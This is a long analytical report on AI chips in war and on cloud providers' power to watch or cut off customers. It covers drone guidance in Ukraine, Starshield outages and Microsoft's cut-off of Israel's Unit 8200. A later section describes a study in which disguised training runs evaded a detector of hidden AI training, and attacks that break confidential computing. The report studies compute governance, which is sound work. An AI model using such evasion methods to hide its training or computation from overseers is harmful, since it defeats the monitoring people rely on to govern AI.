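Most of the small attack drones that Ukraine has flown had no AI chip on board. A soldier steers the drone by radio, watching video from its camera through goggles, while a simple onboard processor adjusts the motors hundreds of times a second to keep the drone level. *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, reports that Ukraine built about 2 million drones in 2024 and began buying 10,000 with AI on board, equal to half of one per cent of the number built.

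A weapon can work without its own AI chip, but Tan thinks that autonomous weapons and real-time battlefield decisions still require physical access to chips, mainly because radio links often fail.

### How a weapon loses its connection

A jammer broadcasts powerful radio noise on the frequencies a drone uses, so the drone's receiver can't pick out the operator's signal. Russian units protect valuable equipment with portable jammers that reach 200 to 300 metres, according to CSIS, and use larger ones with their own generators to cover much wider areas. Ukraine's long-range drones have to cross a strip of jamming 60 kilometres wide along the border. Ukraine's jammers also frequently disrupt its own drones.

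A drone that flies at 30 metres per second and loses the link to its pilot 600 metres from its target must fly the last 20 seconds without control from the ground. A lorry driving at 36 kilometres an hour covers 200 metres in that time, so a drone that only holds its course will miss it. Even a portable jammer cuts off the pilot for the last 7 to 10 seconds.

Neither Ukraine nor Russia publishes a count of the drones it loses to jamming. In May 2023, researchers at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London think tank, estimated that Ukraine was losing about 10,000 drones a month from all causes, and considered Russian jamming one of the main causes. Ukraine has since built far more drones, and both sides have changed their radios and jammers many times, so the figure is a poor guide to losses in 2026.

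Hills and buildings also block radio signals. A drone usually descends as it nears its target, and it may drop out of the operator's line of sight just when steering matters most. A second drone can relay the signal from higher up, but units don't always have one.

Transmitting can also give away a position, because an enemy with directional antennas can locate the source of a signal. For this reason, Ukrainian crews keep many of their radars off until a network of microphones detects a drone or missile. A drone that relied on a distant chip would have to transmit video continuously. At 5 megabits per second, a minute of video is about 37 megabytes, while a message with a vehicle's type and coordinates fits into 100 bytes. A drone that processes the video on board can avoid transmitting for most of its flight.

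Delay is a further problem. CSIS reports that Ukrainian pilots contend with signal delays of two to three seconds, during which a drone at 30 metres per second flies 60 to 90 metres. Over such short distances, the signal's travel time accounts for almost none of this delay. Some defensive weapons have even less time to respond. A rocket-propelled grenade fired at a tank from 100 metres away, at 300 metres per second, arrives in a third of a second. A signal could reach a chip 1,000 kilometres away and return in 10 milliseconds, so distance alone wouldn't rule out a remote chip, but the crew's lives would depend on the connection working in that third of a second.

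A training run can continue while technicians repair the customer's broken connection, but a small drone has enough battery for perhaps 20 minutes, and nobody can reach it for repairs.

### What a drone can carry

A chip on a drone draws power from the same battery as the motors, and its weight shortens the flight. It also turns almost all its electricity into heat, which a data centre removes with powerful fans or liquid cooling. Drone makers therefore use embedded modules, small boards that combine a processor with memory and draw tens of watts at most. Nvidia's Jetson AGX Orin is one of the more powerful modules. The table compares it with Nvidia's B200, a data-centre chip, using the manufacturer's peak figures. It assumes a 20-minute flight, a battery that stores 200 watt-hours per kilogram, and language models with four bits per parameter.

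| | Jetson AGX Orin | B200 |
|---|---|---|
| Power | 15 to 60 watts | about 1,000 watts |
| Battery needed for the chip alone | up to 0.1 kilograms | 1.7 kilograms |
| 8-bit operations per second | 0.14 × 10¹⁵ | 4.5 × 10¹⁵ |
| Memory | 64 gigabytes | 180 gigabytes |
| Data read from memory per second | 0.2 terabytes | 8 terabytes |
| Time per token, 7 billion parameters | 17 milliseconds | 0.4 milliseconds |
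| Time per token, 70 billion parameters | 170 milliseconds | 4 milliseconds |

The times per token count only the reading of parameters from memory, so actual times are longer. The module could run a 7-billion-parameter language model faster than anyone reads. It has enough memory for a 70-billion-parameter model but would produce at most six tokens a second with it. The large driving model that Parsa and colleagues examined reads about 640 gigabytes per decision, which would take the module more than three seconds. In that time, a drone flying at 30 metres per second would travel more than 90 metres.

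Recognising a vehicle in a picture takes far less. A small image-recognition network has about ten million parameters and needs roughly 30 billion operations per picture. At 30 pictures a second, that is less than 1 per cent of the module's peak speed. Many Ukrainian drones use much weaker chips than the module's. One company told CSIS that its guidance unit, including the camera and computer, costs $50 to $100.

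Small models may be the better choice for this work anyway. A team in Ukraine's defence ministry found that several specialised models, each trained on one kind of footage, were much more accurate than a single large one. These small models can find and follow a type of vehicle they saw in training, but they can't assess an unfamiliar scene as a large model might.

### Hit rates with and without onboard guidance

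In the systems Ukraine used in 2024, a human pilot flew the drone to the area and chose the target. The onboard computer then steered the final approach and could finish it without a link to the pilot. The CSIS study estimates that this raised the share of successful strikes from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent.

If a fraction p of strikes succeed, an army needs 1/p drones on average for each success:

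| Who steers the final approach | Successful strikes | Drones per success |
|---|---|---|
| Typical pilot | 10 to 20 per cent | 5 to 10 |
| Highly skilled pilot | 30 to 50 per cent | 2 to 3.3 |
| Onboard computer | 70 to 80 per cent | 1.3 to 1.4 |

The results agree fairly well with another figure in the study, that units with onboard guidance needed one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. But the gain over skilled pilots is much smaller, about 1.5 to 2.5 times. Part of the improvement also comes from replacing unskilled pilots, who would often miss even over a perfect link. Nobody has published how much of the improvement comes from surviving jamming.

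All these rates come from interviews with soldiers, officials and drone manufacturers, not from a controlled trial. Manufacturers have an interest in reporting high numbers. A drone counted as successful if it came down within what operators call a reasonable radius, so a success might disable a tank without destroying it.

Sources disagree about moving targets. CSIS describes a widely used guidance system that can supposedly strike vehicles travelling at up to 80 kilometres an hour. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s AI drones have 18 months to outpace Russia* reports that Ukraine's AI drones can't yet hit moving trucks. If Euromaidan Press is right, the 70 to 80 per cent must come mostly from stationary targets.

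More recent figures don't settle the question because they include hits but not misses. *Ukraine kept its battlefield receipts for allied cashback* (Averre, 2026) reports that Ukraine's defence ministry recorded about 105,800 drone hits in January 2026 and 257,264 in October. Troops upload video of each strike and specialists check it, so the counts are better supported than most wartime claims. But they combine hits by drones with and without onboard guidance, and the increase could simply mean that Ukraine flew more drones.

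### Nvidia modules in Russian weapons

Ukrainian intelligence has found embedded AI modules in several Russian weapons since 2025. In June 2025 it reported that Russia was using the V2U drone in the Sumy region, and that the drone had Nvidia Jetson Orin chips and software that searches for and selects targets by itself (OECD, *Russian V2U AI-Powered Strike Drone Deployed in Ukraine*, 2025). Three months earlier, CSIS had written that no weapon in the war was yet fully autonomous.

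Later that month, Ukraine's military intelligence agency gave UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian government outlet, its analysis of an upgraded Geran-2, the Russian version of Iran's Shahed-136 attack drone. Litnarovych's *Russia Deploys Upgraded Shahed Drones With Nvidia AI and Western Tech* describes the drone as a significant advance on the standard model. On 12 August 2026, the agency said it had also identified a Jetson Orin in a new Russian missile and published photographs of the parts, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukrainian intelligence identifies AI module in new Russian missile* (2026).

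The clearest case of a weapon operating without a communications link is a Russian Molniya drone that struck a Ukrainian facility. Investigators found a camera and an onboard computer in the wreckage but no visible control antenna, according to TechRadar's *Autonomous AI Russian 'Molniya' drone could be using the Nvidia Jetson Orin*. Ukraine believes the drone may have navigated and chosen its target without a human. It is less certain here than in the other cases that the computer was an Nvidia Jetson.

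Ukraine, one side in the war, publishes these reports partly to persuade other governments to tighten sanctions. The photographs and recovered parts are strong evidence that the weapons contained the modules. They show much less about how well the weapons work, since a drone with a capable computer can still pick the wrong target.

### Weapons that do work over a link

In December 2024 Ukrainian forces attacked Russian positions near the village of Lyptsi with dozens of ground robots and drones and no infantry. People controlled all the machines remotely. The long-range drone that reportedly carried out up to 80 per cent of the successful attacks on Russian oil refineries also relied on a human pilot for most of its final approach. One of its operators described a target more than 1,250 kilometres away, but Ukrainian officials would not tell CSIS how the link between pilot and drone worked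 at that distance.

Better equipment can overcome some jamming. In 2024 Shield AI, an American company, tested its V-BAT reconnaissance aircraft in Ukraine against seven powerful jammers at once. The aircraft carried software that works out its position without GPS, and it passed. In the second part of the trial it flew 95 kilometres into contested territory and sent back the position of an air-defence battery, which Ukrainian rocket artillery struck. Ukrainian and Russian forces also fly drones that unwind a thin optical fibre behind them. Radio jamming does not affect the fibre, and the drone needs no AI on board. However, the length of the fibre limits the drone's range, and the fibre can snag or break.

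Satellites extend remote control much further. *The real cost of Ukraine's Starshield limits* (Cook, 2026) reports that Ukrainian pilots use Starshield, the military version of SpaceX's Starlink internet service, to attack targets up to 200 kilometres behind the front and to ram Russian attack drones with interceptors. A distant AI chip could guide a weapon over the same link, so Starshield is a fair test of whether such a link is dependable enough for this.

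The Starshield satellite service failed in October 2026. Ukraine reported that a slowdown in the service was making drones stop in mid-flight and fall (CBS News, *Elon Musk's Starlink and Starshield, and what they mean to Ukraine* (2026)). Regimental commander Yevhen Karas said the shutdown lasted only a day but had caused missions to fail and drones to crash (AP, *What to know about Starshield and why its disruption rattled Ukraine’s forces* (2026)).

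In mid-November, after the connection had returned, Ukrainian soldiers told Cook that drones on Starshield still couldn't exceed 160 kilometres an hour, about half the previous speed of some of the most-used models. President Zelensky said interceptors lost contact with their pilots above that speed and so could not catch Russia's jet-powered drones. He also said SpaceX denied imposing restrictions and blamed a technical problem. Elon Musk had said earlier that the use of Starshield was up to the US government, which has not commented publicly.

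The measured effect on air defence was small at first. NV's *ISW finds Ukraine’s jet-drone defenses remain strong despite Starshield problems* (2026) cites figures from the Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank, showing that Ukraine's interception rate for jet-powered drones fell from 77 to about 74 per cent. Aircraft and missiles also shoot down drones, which may be why the rate fell so little. But Ukraine's prime minister expected up to 6,500 jet-powered drones in November, twelve times as many as in August. At that volume, a drop of three percentage points would let about 195 more drones through in a month. By mid-November the institute thought the limits would put significantly more strain on the other defences.

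Ukraine could not restore the service itself, whoever caused the outage. Neither enemy jamming nor a hill had blocked the signal. An onboard chip would have let a drone in mid-flight finish its approach, which is a stronger argument for having one than the milliseconds it saves.

### Delta, Maven and servers in the field

Command systems have different needs from drones. Ukraine's Delta command system combines drone video, satellite pictures, sensor readings and soldiers' reports into a shared map on officers' phones and tablets. It takes in tens of terabytes a day. Averre reports that the organisation Aerorozvidka began developing it in 2015 and that all levels of Ukraine's forces were using it by August 2025.

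On 4 February 2023 the Ukrainian government allowed the military to put Delta on cloud servers outside the country, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine to introduce Delta situational awareness system for military* (2023). The defence ministry said this would protect Delta from missiles as well as cyberattacks (Interfax-Ukraine's *Govt of Ukraine decides to introduce Delta system in Defense Forces*). RUSI's *Cloud Capabilities and Obstacles to Adoption for NATO* explains that work spread over many data centres is harder to target, and other machines can take over if some fail. Keeping Delta's servers on site would have been a weakness, because Russia can hit a building in Kyiv much more easily than one in a NATO country.

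However, soldiers need a connection to use it, and CSIS's *Does Ukraine Already Have Functional CJADC2 Technology?* notes that this causes difficulties where internet access is poor. Delta's mobile app can work offline, but a map that has not updated for an hour may show a tank that is no longer there. The arrangement has worked well enough for others to copy it. Germany is set to become the first NATO country to use Delta and will adapt it for its own forces, according to Mukhina's *Germany set to be first NATO country to use DELTA* (2026). UNITED24 Media reports that NATO also wants a jointly funded cloud system to combine data from sensors that each country buys for itself.

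The American counterpart is the Maven Smart System, which the software company Palantir builds for the Pentagon. It grew out of Project Maven, a 2017 programme that used AI to find objects in drone video. Maven combines satellite pictures, video and other reports, marks possible targets, and helps officers pass an approved target to a unit that can strike it. It runs on cloud servers, some of them in classified data centres. After a series of exercises, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps judged that about 20 people with Maven could do targeting work that had taken some 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Other software and weapons have also improved since 2003, so Maven accounts for only part of that reduction.

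Much of what Delta does is store, send and display data, which ordinary processors can handle without a powerful AI chip. Its video analysis is more demanding. CSIS reports that AI analysis of recorded footage uses so much computing that the Ukrainian team reserves it for the footage that people find hardest to read. More rented AI chips would help the team analyze more footage.

An army that expects to lose its connection can bring a server with it. A server with eight B300 chips has enough fast memory to hold Kimi K3 at four bits per parameter. Such a server weighs well over 100 kilograms and draws about 14 kilowatts. A small drone couldn't carry or power it, but a lorry with a generator could, and the generator would burn roughly 100 litres of diesel a day. Since 2023, Amazon has offered the Pentagon a data centre in a shipping container for places with poor connections or none.

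A headquarters with such a server could keep using a large model even if an enemy cut every cable and jammed every satellite link. But it would also have a hot, noisy generator beside it and an expensive target to protect. Smaller servers with one or two chips are easier to hide and are enough for many tasks, such as searching reports or analysing a few video streams.

### From hours to fractions of a second

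Tan's phrase "real-time battlefield decisions" covers decisions with very different deadlines. The times in this table are approximate.

| Decision | Time available | Where the chip can be |
|---|---|---|
| Planning an operation or its supplies | Hours to days | Anywhere |
| Choosing targets to propose to a commander | Minutes | Anywhere with a working link, otherwise in a field server |
| Warning of an incoming drone or missile | Seconds | Near the sensors, or remote if the link is reliable |
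| Steering a weapon on its final approach | Fractions of a second | On board |
| Keeping a drone level | Milliseconds | On board, but a simple processor is enough |

Staff planning hardly needs a fast connection. The operator of the long-range drone told CSIS that a mission plan usually ran to 15 or 20 pages and described the flight minute by minute. The route commonly had more than 1,000 points, chosen to avoid air defences. A computer in another country could help prepare such a plan overnight, and the drone would carry the result. Losing the connection for an hour during planning might delay the attack but would not otherwise affect it.

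Target nomination, the step in which software or an analyst proposes targets to a commander, usually allows a few minutes. Software marks likely vehicles in the video, people check them, and an officer decides whether to attack. A network delay of a fifth of a second makes no difference. But the time available depends on the target. An artillery piece under a camouflage net may stay in place all day, while a car at 36 kilometres an hour is 600 metres away after one minute. A ten-minute outage would therefore matter little when the target is the artillery piece, but it would mean losing the car.

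Air-defence warnings have to arrive quickly. Detections from Ukraine's microphone network usually appear on the Delta map within 12 seconds. At each station, a small computer beside the microphone identifies the sound, so the station doesn't have to stream a continuous recording to a data centre. Reports from civilians' phones reach a map for air-defence officers in two to seven seconds. These systems combine local chips with a network, and a brief network interruption delays warnings but doesn't stop the sensors.

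Steering is the only weapons task that has to happen on board in nearly every case where the link might fail. A human pilot or a distant chip can steer a weapon over a good connection, as the refinery attacks showed. The simple processor that keeps a drone level is on board even when a human flies it, and is unrelated to export controls on AI chips.

### How advanced the chip has to be

Tan writes about physical access to chips, but the export rules concern advanced ones. BIS measures a chip's performance by multiplying its speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. The main threshold in its October 2023 rule was 4,800. An H100 does about 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives 16,000. The Jetson AGX Orin does about 140 trillion, which gives roughly 1,100. The cheap guidance units in many Ukrainian drones must score far lower.

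The modules in Russian weapons are therefore not the chips that the US government has tried to keep out of Chinese data centres. Separate sanctions forbid sales of such electronics to Russia, but the recovered parts show that Russia has obtained them. These modules are harder to control than racks of servers because they are small and have thousands of civilian uses in robots and cameras.

Embedded modules are approaching the 2023 threshold, however. Nvidia's newer Jetson Thor, which draws up to 130 watts, scores about 4,100 by the same calculation. A successor twice as fast would pass the threshold. BIS would then have to restrict a component made for robots, raise the threshold, or exempt embedded modules.

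The model on board can be trained on a rented chip. Breaking Defense (2025) reports that Ukraine took publicly available AI models, retrained them on its own combat data and put them on drones. The defence ministry lets approved companies train models on selected footage inside a protected computer system, so they don't need to take the sensitive data away. When a new type of drone appears, the microphone network's developers collect recordings for about a week, retrain their model and send the update to the stations remotely.

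Training a small image-recognition network takes little computing. Training on a million pictures, each used 100 times, takes about 9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP if each picture requires three times as much work as in ordinary use. A single H100 at 40 per cent of its peak 16-bit speed would finish in a little over six hours, but small networks seldom use a large chip that well, so a day is more realistic. A good gaming computer could do it in several days.

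Restrictions on renting chips would do little to prevent developers from training drone guidance models. The BIS rule of November 2026 concerns remote access to hardware in data centres (Haslam, 2026, *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access*). A developer who can train a guidance model on one ordinary graphics card doesn't need a data centre, and the drone doesn't need one in flight.

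Tan is right that some weapons need a chip on board, but evidence from Ukraine suggests that a modest one is usually enough. Physical access to advanced chips matters more for field headquarters and larger machines, such as warships and heavy ground vehicles. These can supply several kilowatts of power and the necessary cooling, so they could run a large model without a network connection. It is still unclear how much such a model would improve their decisions, because the published results from Ukraine cover small models doing narrow tasks.

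War also limits what an army can safely rent. In peacetime, a Chinese headquarters could do much of its planning on American chips in Singapore if the owner allowed it. In a war with the United States, it would have to expect to lose access to them on the first day, so it would need its own advanced chips even for work that can wait for hours.

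## Secret work and the provider's power to watch or cut off

Anyone who rents chips has to trust their owner not to look at the work or stop it. An army that plans its operations on rented chips has more to lose than a company that fine-tunes a model on its sales documents.

### What the provider can see

A cloud company can't run its business without learning a good deal about its customers. It has to send bills, replace failing chips and catch people who pay with stolen cards. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), which Heim and Egan wrote with several colleagues, lists what providers collect and how easily a customer could falsify it:

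| Information | Does the provider collect it? | Can the customer falsify it? |
|---|---|---|
| Name, payment details, internet address, type of device | Yes | Much of it |
| Type and number of chips, hours of use | Yes, for billing | Hardly at all |
| Power draw, traffic between servers | Yes, for maintenance | Only by changing how the program runs, which probably slows it |
| How busy each chip and its memory are | Some providers do | Only by changing how the program runs, which probably slows it |
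| The customer's code and data | Normally not | Does not arise |

A provider can use billing records alone to calculate the most computation a customer could have done. A customer who rents 2,304 GB200s for 100 days can do at most about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, even with every chip at full speed. That is too little to train a model like Grok 4, which took ten times as much. But the records don't show whether the customer trained one large model or fifty small ones.

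The last row of the table describes what providers choose to do, which the hardware in an ordinary machine doesn't enforce. Customers can encrypt their files on disk and on the network, but a chip can't normally calculate with encrypted numbers, so the data must be readable in memory while the program runs. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, point out that anyone who controls the hypervisor or has physical access to the machine could read a customer's questions, the model's answers and the model's parameters. A bare-metal server has no hypervisor, but the provider's technicians can still open the case.

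Providers say they don't inspect customers' work, and they have a strong commercial reason to keep that promise. But in six interviews for *Governing Through the Cloud*, large and small cloud companies said they often collect figures on how their chips and clusters are running, which they use to improve their service. Customers can't easily check how far this monitoring goes.

Governments can also make a provider hand over data. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets the American government collect information on foreigners from cloud companies. Tan thinks Chinese companies probably prefer to rent chips outside the United States because Washington has more legal and practical power to collect intelligence inside its own borders. He has little direct evidence for this, and distance may also explain the preference, since Singapore is much closer to Shanghai than California is. Renting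 abroad gives only partial protection if the provider is American, because the CLOUD Act of 2018 lets American authorities demand data that an American provider controls, wherever it is stored.

### Telling training from other work

Besides checking network traffic, as Heim and Egan suggested, a provider can look at how the chips behave. Training a frontier model keeps tens of thousands of chips steadily busy for weeks, and the extra arithmetic needed to calculate parameter changes uses energy, which is hard to hide.

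In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) recorded nine basic readings, such as power draw, temperature and memory in use, once a second on nine models of Nvidia GPU. The 1,404 runs included training, inference and unrelated work such as video processing. Their program used the readings to tell training from everything else with 98.2 per cent accuracy.

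They then tried to fool the detector by inventing 20 families of disguise for training runs over five rounds, improving the detector after each round. On kinds of disguise it had not seen before, its accuracy still averaged about 95 per cent for most families, but fell below 90 per cent for five of the 20. On the hardest cases it ranged from 43 to 87 per cent. A customer who puts in enough effort can therefore sometimes hide a training run, at least on one chip. The detector caught almost every run that used several chips, and training a frontier model takes thousands.

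Even a low error rate can produce mostly false alarms when few machines are training models. Suppose a provider checks 10,000 machines, of which 100 are training a model. At the rates Rahman and Tajdari measured across their whole collection, it would catch 99 of the 100 and wrongly flag about 300 others, so about three in four flags would be mistakes. That share would be much lower among very large clusters, where training is a common use, and there the provider could simply ask the customer.

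These readings come from the chip's own software, which a dishonest data centre owner might falsify. Gargiulo (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, used a separate probe to measure the electricity going into a single H200 and classified its work as training, inference or neither with 97 per cent accuracy. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) addresses a harder case, in which an inspector has only one meter for a whole data centre and smaller training runs add similar rhythms in the background.

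Reinforcement learning may be harder to classify because much of it consists of a model attempting tasks, which is inference. Correctly identifying a job as training also doesn't reveal its purpose, since a network learning to find tanks in photographs may draw power in much the same way as one learning to find tumours.

### What a customer check can establish

"Know your customer" checks, which Heim and Egan wanted for the largest renters, can establish that a company exists, who its directors are and which bank account pays the bill. For a customer that wants a frontier-sized cluster, a provider can also commission an investigator's report on who ultimately owns the company, as banks do with risky clients. *Governing Through the Cloud* describes this as feasible because so few customers want clusters that large.

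The checks are weaker against someone who prepares for them. Besides the shell companies and split jobs that Heim and Egan expected, Tan points to virtual private networks, which disguise a user's location. Because a check happens at a particular moment, it also can't show who logs in six months later, or whether the customer has let a third company use its chips.

Verifying a customer's name also does not reveal what the customer is doing. Microsoft knew that Israel's defence ministry was its customer, but it said in 2025 that it had not known what one of the ministry's units was storing on its servers.

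### Encrypting data while the chip uses it

Confidential computing is meant to let a customer use a machine without its owner being able to read the data. On Nvidia's chips, it works with a similar feature in Intel's or AMD's processors. The processor creates a virtual machine and encrypts its memory with keys that the hypervisor never receives. The GPU starts in a protected mode and encrypts its traffic with the processor. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports that the H100 left its own memory and its direct links to other GPUs unprotected, and that the Blackwell generation encrypts both. The paper predates wide rental of Blackwell chips in this mode.

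The customer also needs proof that the protection is on. In a process called attestation, the hardware computes a digital fingerprint of the software it has loaded and signs it with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. The customer's computer compares the fingerprint with the expected one and sends the model and data only if they match. The customer then has to trust Nvidia and either Intel or AMD, but in principle not the cloud company.

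Asad and Grunseid measured the cost by running the same jobs on the same eight-GPU B200 server with the protection on and off:

| Job | Loss of speed |
|---|---|
| Inference on one GPU, well configured | under 1 per cent |
| Inference on four GPUs, well configured | about 1.5 per cent |
| Inference on eight GPUs, well configured | about 3 per cent |
| Training on eight GPUs | 10 to 13 per cent |
| Inference with unsuitable software or settings | 30 to 40 per cent |

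The arithmetic runs at full speed, but encrypting everything that goes in and out of each GPU causes delays. Each command from the processor takes about 12 microseconds longer. In one test that sent 181 separate commands per step, each step took 2.4 times as long. When the software packed the commands into a single bundle, the slowdown was 4 per cent. Encryption slows training more because the GPUs exchange so much data.

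Both researchers work at a company called Confidential.ai, so they have some reason to hope for low figures, but they also published the unfavourable ones. A loss of 10 to 13 per cent would add five or six days to the six-week run described earlier for Kimi K2. The loss on 2,048 chips could well be larger, because the tests covered only one server, not the network between servers.

Even when a customer encrypts its work, the provider can see the number of chips, the hours and the power draw, and it can turn the machine off. Attestation might also help with oversight. *Governing Through the Cloud* suggests that a customer could one day use it to prove something about a training run, such as what kind of data went into it, without revealing the data.

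### Attacks on the encryption

Asad and Grunseid measured the overhead of the protection and assumed that it was secure, but other researchers have repeatedly found ways to break it. In 2025 a team from American universities published TEE.fail, an attack on the newest Intel and AMD processors that uses extra hardware fitted to the server's memory. SecurityWeek reports that the attack also undermines attestation for Nvidia's GPUs, because this attestation depends on the processor's protected virtual machine. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) describes another attack, from September 2026, in which someone with control of the server and physical access to it can feed the processor old encrypted data in place of new.

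Intel (2025) says its product is not meant to prevent physical attacks like TEE.fail, and AMD takes the same position. That is reasonable if the customer fears hackers, other tenants or a curious employee with only software access, but it does little to reassure a customer who fears the provider itself or the government of the country where the server is located, since both can physically reach the server.

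In July 2026, SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* reported that researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden had found a weakness in the usual attestation method, which checks which software is running but not which server the customer has reached. An attacker who has compromised another machine could therefore receive data meant for a sound server without tampering with that server. The team tried seven ways of tying the proof to the connection, and none stopped this.

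Confidential computing still protects hospitals and banks much better than a provider's promise not to look at their data, because it makes spying difficult and expensive. But an intelligence agency has to assume that a rival state would pay for it.

### Intercepted calls on Microsoft's cloud

Intelligence analysts can usually wait for their results, so secrecy is the main obstacle to doing their work on rented chips. Israel's Unit 8200, which intercepts communications for the army, rented from Microsoft on a very large scale.

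+972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*, published in August 2025 as part of a joint investigation with Local Call and the Guardian, draws on leaked Microsoft documents and interviews with 11 Microsoft and Israeli intelligence sources. Yossi Sariel, the commander of an Israeli intelligence unit, wanted to store the calls of millions of Palestinians in the West Bank and Gaza, but the unit's own servers could hold only those of tens of thousands of suspects. After he met Microsoft's chief executive in late 2021, engineers from both organisations built a separate area for the unit within Azure, Microsoft's cloud. Sources said the goal was to store "a million calls an hour". Three said the unit had used the stored calls to plan airstrikes in Gaza.

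By July 2025 Microsoft's data centres in the Netherlands held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data, equal to about 200 million hours of audio. The documents don't show how much of it belonged to Unit 8200. Distance and bandwidth were no obstacle to handling this data remotely. At the audio quality those figures imply, a million three-minute calls an hour would need about 6.4 gigabits per second, which fits on a single fast line. If one AI chip can transcribe 100 hours of speech in an hour, which is a rough guess, 500 chips could keep up.

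The project went ahead although some Israelis doubted that the arrangement was wise. One source said it cost significantly more than buying servers, and others in the unit disliked keeping sensitive material abroad. In 2022 the Justice Ministry warned that European human rights laws might lead to orders "to prevent or restrict services" to Israel.

Microsoft opened a formal review on 15 August 2025, nine days after the investigation appeared, and said that its terms of service prohibit storing data from mass surveillance of civilians (Microsoft's *statement on the issues relating to technology services in Israel and Gaza* (2025)). On 25 September its president, Brad Smith, told employees that the company had found evidence supporting parts of the reporting and had disabled some storage and AI services for a unit of the defence ministry. Smith also said in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*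 that Microsoft had never opened the customer's files. Its investigators had used financial records, internal documents and messages, which showed that the ministry used storage in the Netherlands and AI services.

The records had been there for years, but Microsoft acted only after journalists published what insiders had told them. Smith acknowledged that the Guardian's sources had information Microsoft could not get without breaking its promises to customers. An earlier review had found no evidence of harm, and IHRB's *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict* attributes this partly to the people "who knew most" telling the reviewers the least. The Israeli army said in August that Microsoft had not been working with it on storing or processing data, which is hard to believe given Microsoft's findings.

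### What the cut-off achieved

Unit 8200 had fifty days between the first report and the cut-off to move its data. It appeared to have moved the calls out of the Netherlands within days and planned to transfer them to Amazon's cloud, according to the Guardian's account, quoted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Moving all 11,500 terabytes in a week would require a connection of about 150 gigabits per second. A large data centre can manage that, but the unit may have needed to move only part of the data. *Microsoft’s Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech’s Intermediary Role* (Berger, 2025) cites Israeli officials who said that the unit had made backups and that the army's operations had not suffered.

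A US court case casts some doubt on this. The defendant, accused of taking part in the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, is challenging six recordings of his phone calls. The Yeshiva World's *EVIDENCE AT RISK* reports that, according to a document from Israel's security service, the Shin Bet, Israeli authorities have been unable to access the original files since September 2025 because Microsoft blocked the service that held them. The Yeshiva World is a small outlet, but it bases the story on court filings. If the filings are right, the backups had gaps or did not cover everyone who kept data there.

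Microsoft's response was narrow. Its *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* confirms that the ministry still buys software, cloud services and AI services such as translation. The company is changing how it reviews national security contracts before signing them. The head of its Israeli subsidiary and other senior staff have left. IHRB reports that the company had been alarmed because the servers were in Europe, which brought the project under EU law.

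Berger expects security agencies to rely less on private companies, especially foreign ones, if such cut-offs become common. Agencies could also write stricter contracts. Israel's 2021 agreement with Amazon and Google reportedly forbids the companies from restricting the state's use of their services. If a provider broke such a contract, the customer could sue but would still lose the service.

A commercial customer may get much less warning. In July 2025 the European Union imposed sanctions on Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner in which Russia's Rosneft owns 49 per cent. A few days later Microsoft blocked Nayara's access to its email, Teams accounts and stored data, although Nayara had paid for the licences and neither India nor the United States had sanctioned it. Nayara sued in the Delhi High Court, and Microsoft restored the services about a week after cutting them off. The refinery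 kept running throughout. A company that rents out AI chips can close an account just as quickly as Microsoft blocked these office services.

### Clouds that never touch the internet

The United States has kept much of the convenience of renting by having cloud companies build separate data centres for secret work. Amazon opened one for American intelligence agencies in 2014, and Microsoft, Google and Oracle now compete for similar contracts. These data centres are air-gapped, meaning they have no connection to the internet or any other outside network. Staff with security clearances run them, and agencies connect over the government's own secret networks. In 2024 Microsoft put OpenAI's GPT-4 on such a cloud so analysts could use it on classified material.

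The agencies still share machines and pay for what they use, and the provider still replaces broken parts. But a classified cloud has far fewer customers than a public one, so it has fewer idle machines to lend in an emergency, and new chips and software tend to arrive later. Amazon said in November 2025 that it would invest up to $50 billion in AI and supercomputing capacity for the US government, including its secret and top-secret regions.

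An air gap keeps out foreign hackers and keeps data away from the provider's ordinary employees, but the provider's cleared staff could still, in theory, switch everything off. The US government can accept that risk because the company, its managers and its buildings are all under American law. Israel had no such power over Microsoft. Australia, which has hired Amazon to build a top-secret cloud on Australian soil, will have jurisdiction over the buildings but not over the parent company.

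### OpenAI's models at Los Alamos

Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico, which designed the first atomic bombs, went further and put a commercial model on its own machine. In January 2025, OpenAI agreed to install one of its o-series models, which reason step by step before they answer, on the laboratory's Venado supercomputer. Later that year, Los Alamos moved Venado to a classified network, where researchers from the Livermore and Sandia laboratories can also use it. Venado has 2,560 of Nvidia's GH200 chips, not many more than the number of chips INF Tech rents in Jakarta. Each GH200 combines a processor with a GPU of the H100's generation.

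This arrangement reverses the usual problem of trust. OpenAI normally keeps its parameters on machines that it or its cloud providers control, and customers send their questions to those machines. At Los Alamos the questions stay in the laboratory, and OpenAI has to rely on the laboratory to protect the parameters. A developer might trust a nuclear weapons laboratory with armed guards to do that, but would hesitate to trust an ordinary company.

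Nuclear weapons simulations stay on government machines mainly for secrecy, not to avoid delay. The United States has not tested a nuclear weapon since 1992, so its laboratories rely on simulations to judge whether ageing warheads still work. The programs and their results contain details of weapon designs, which American law treats as secret from the moment someone creates them. A leak could help another country build a better bomb.

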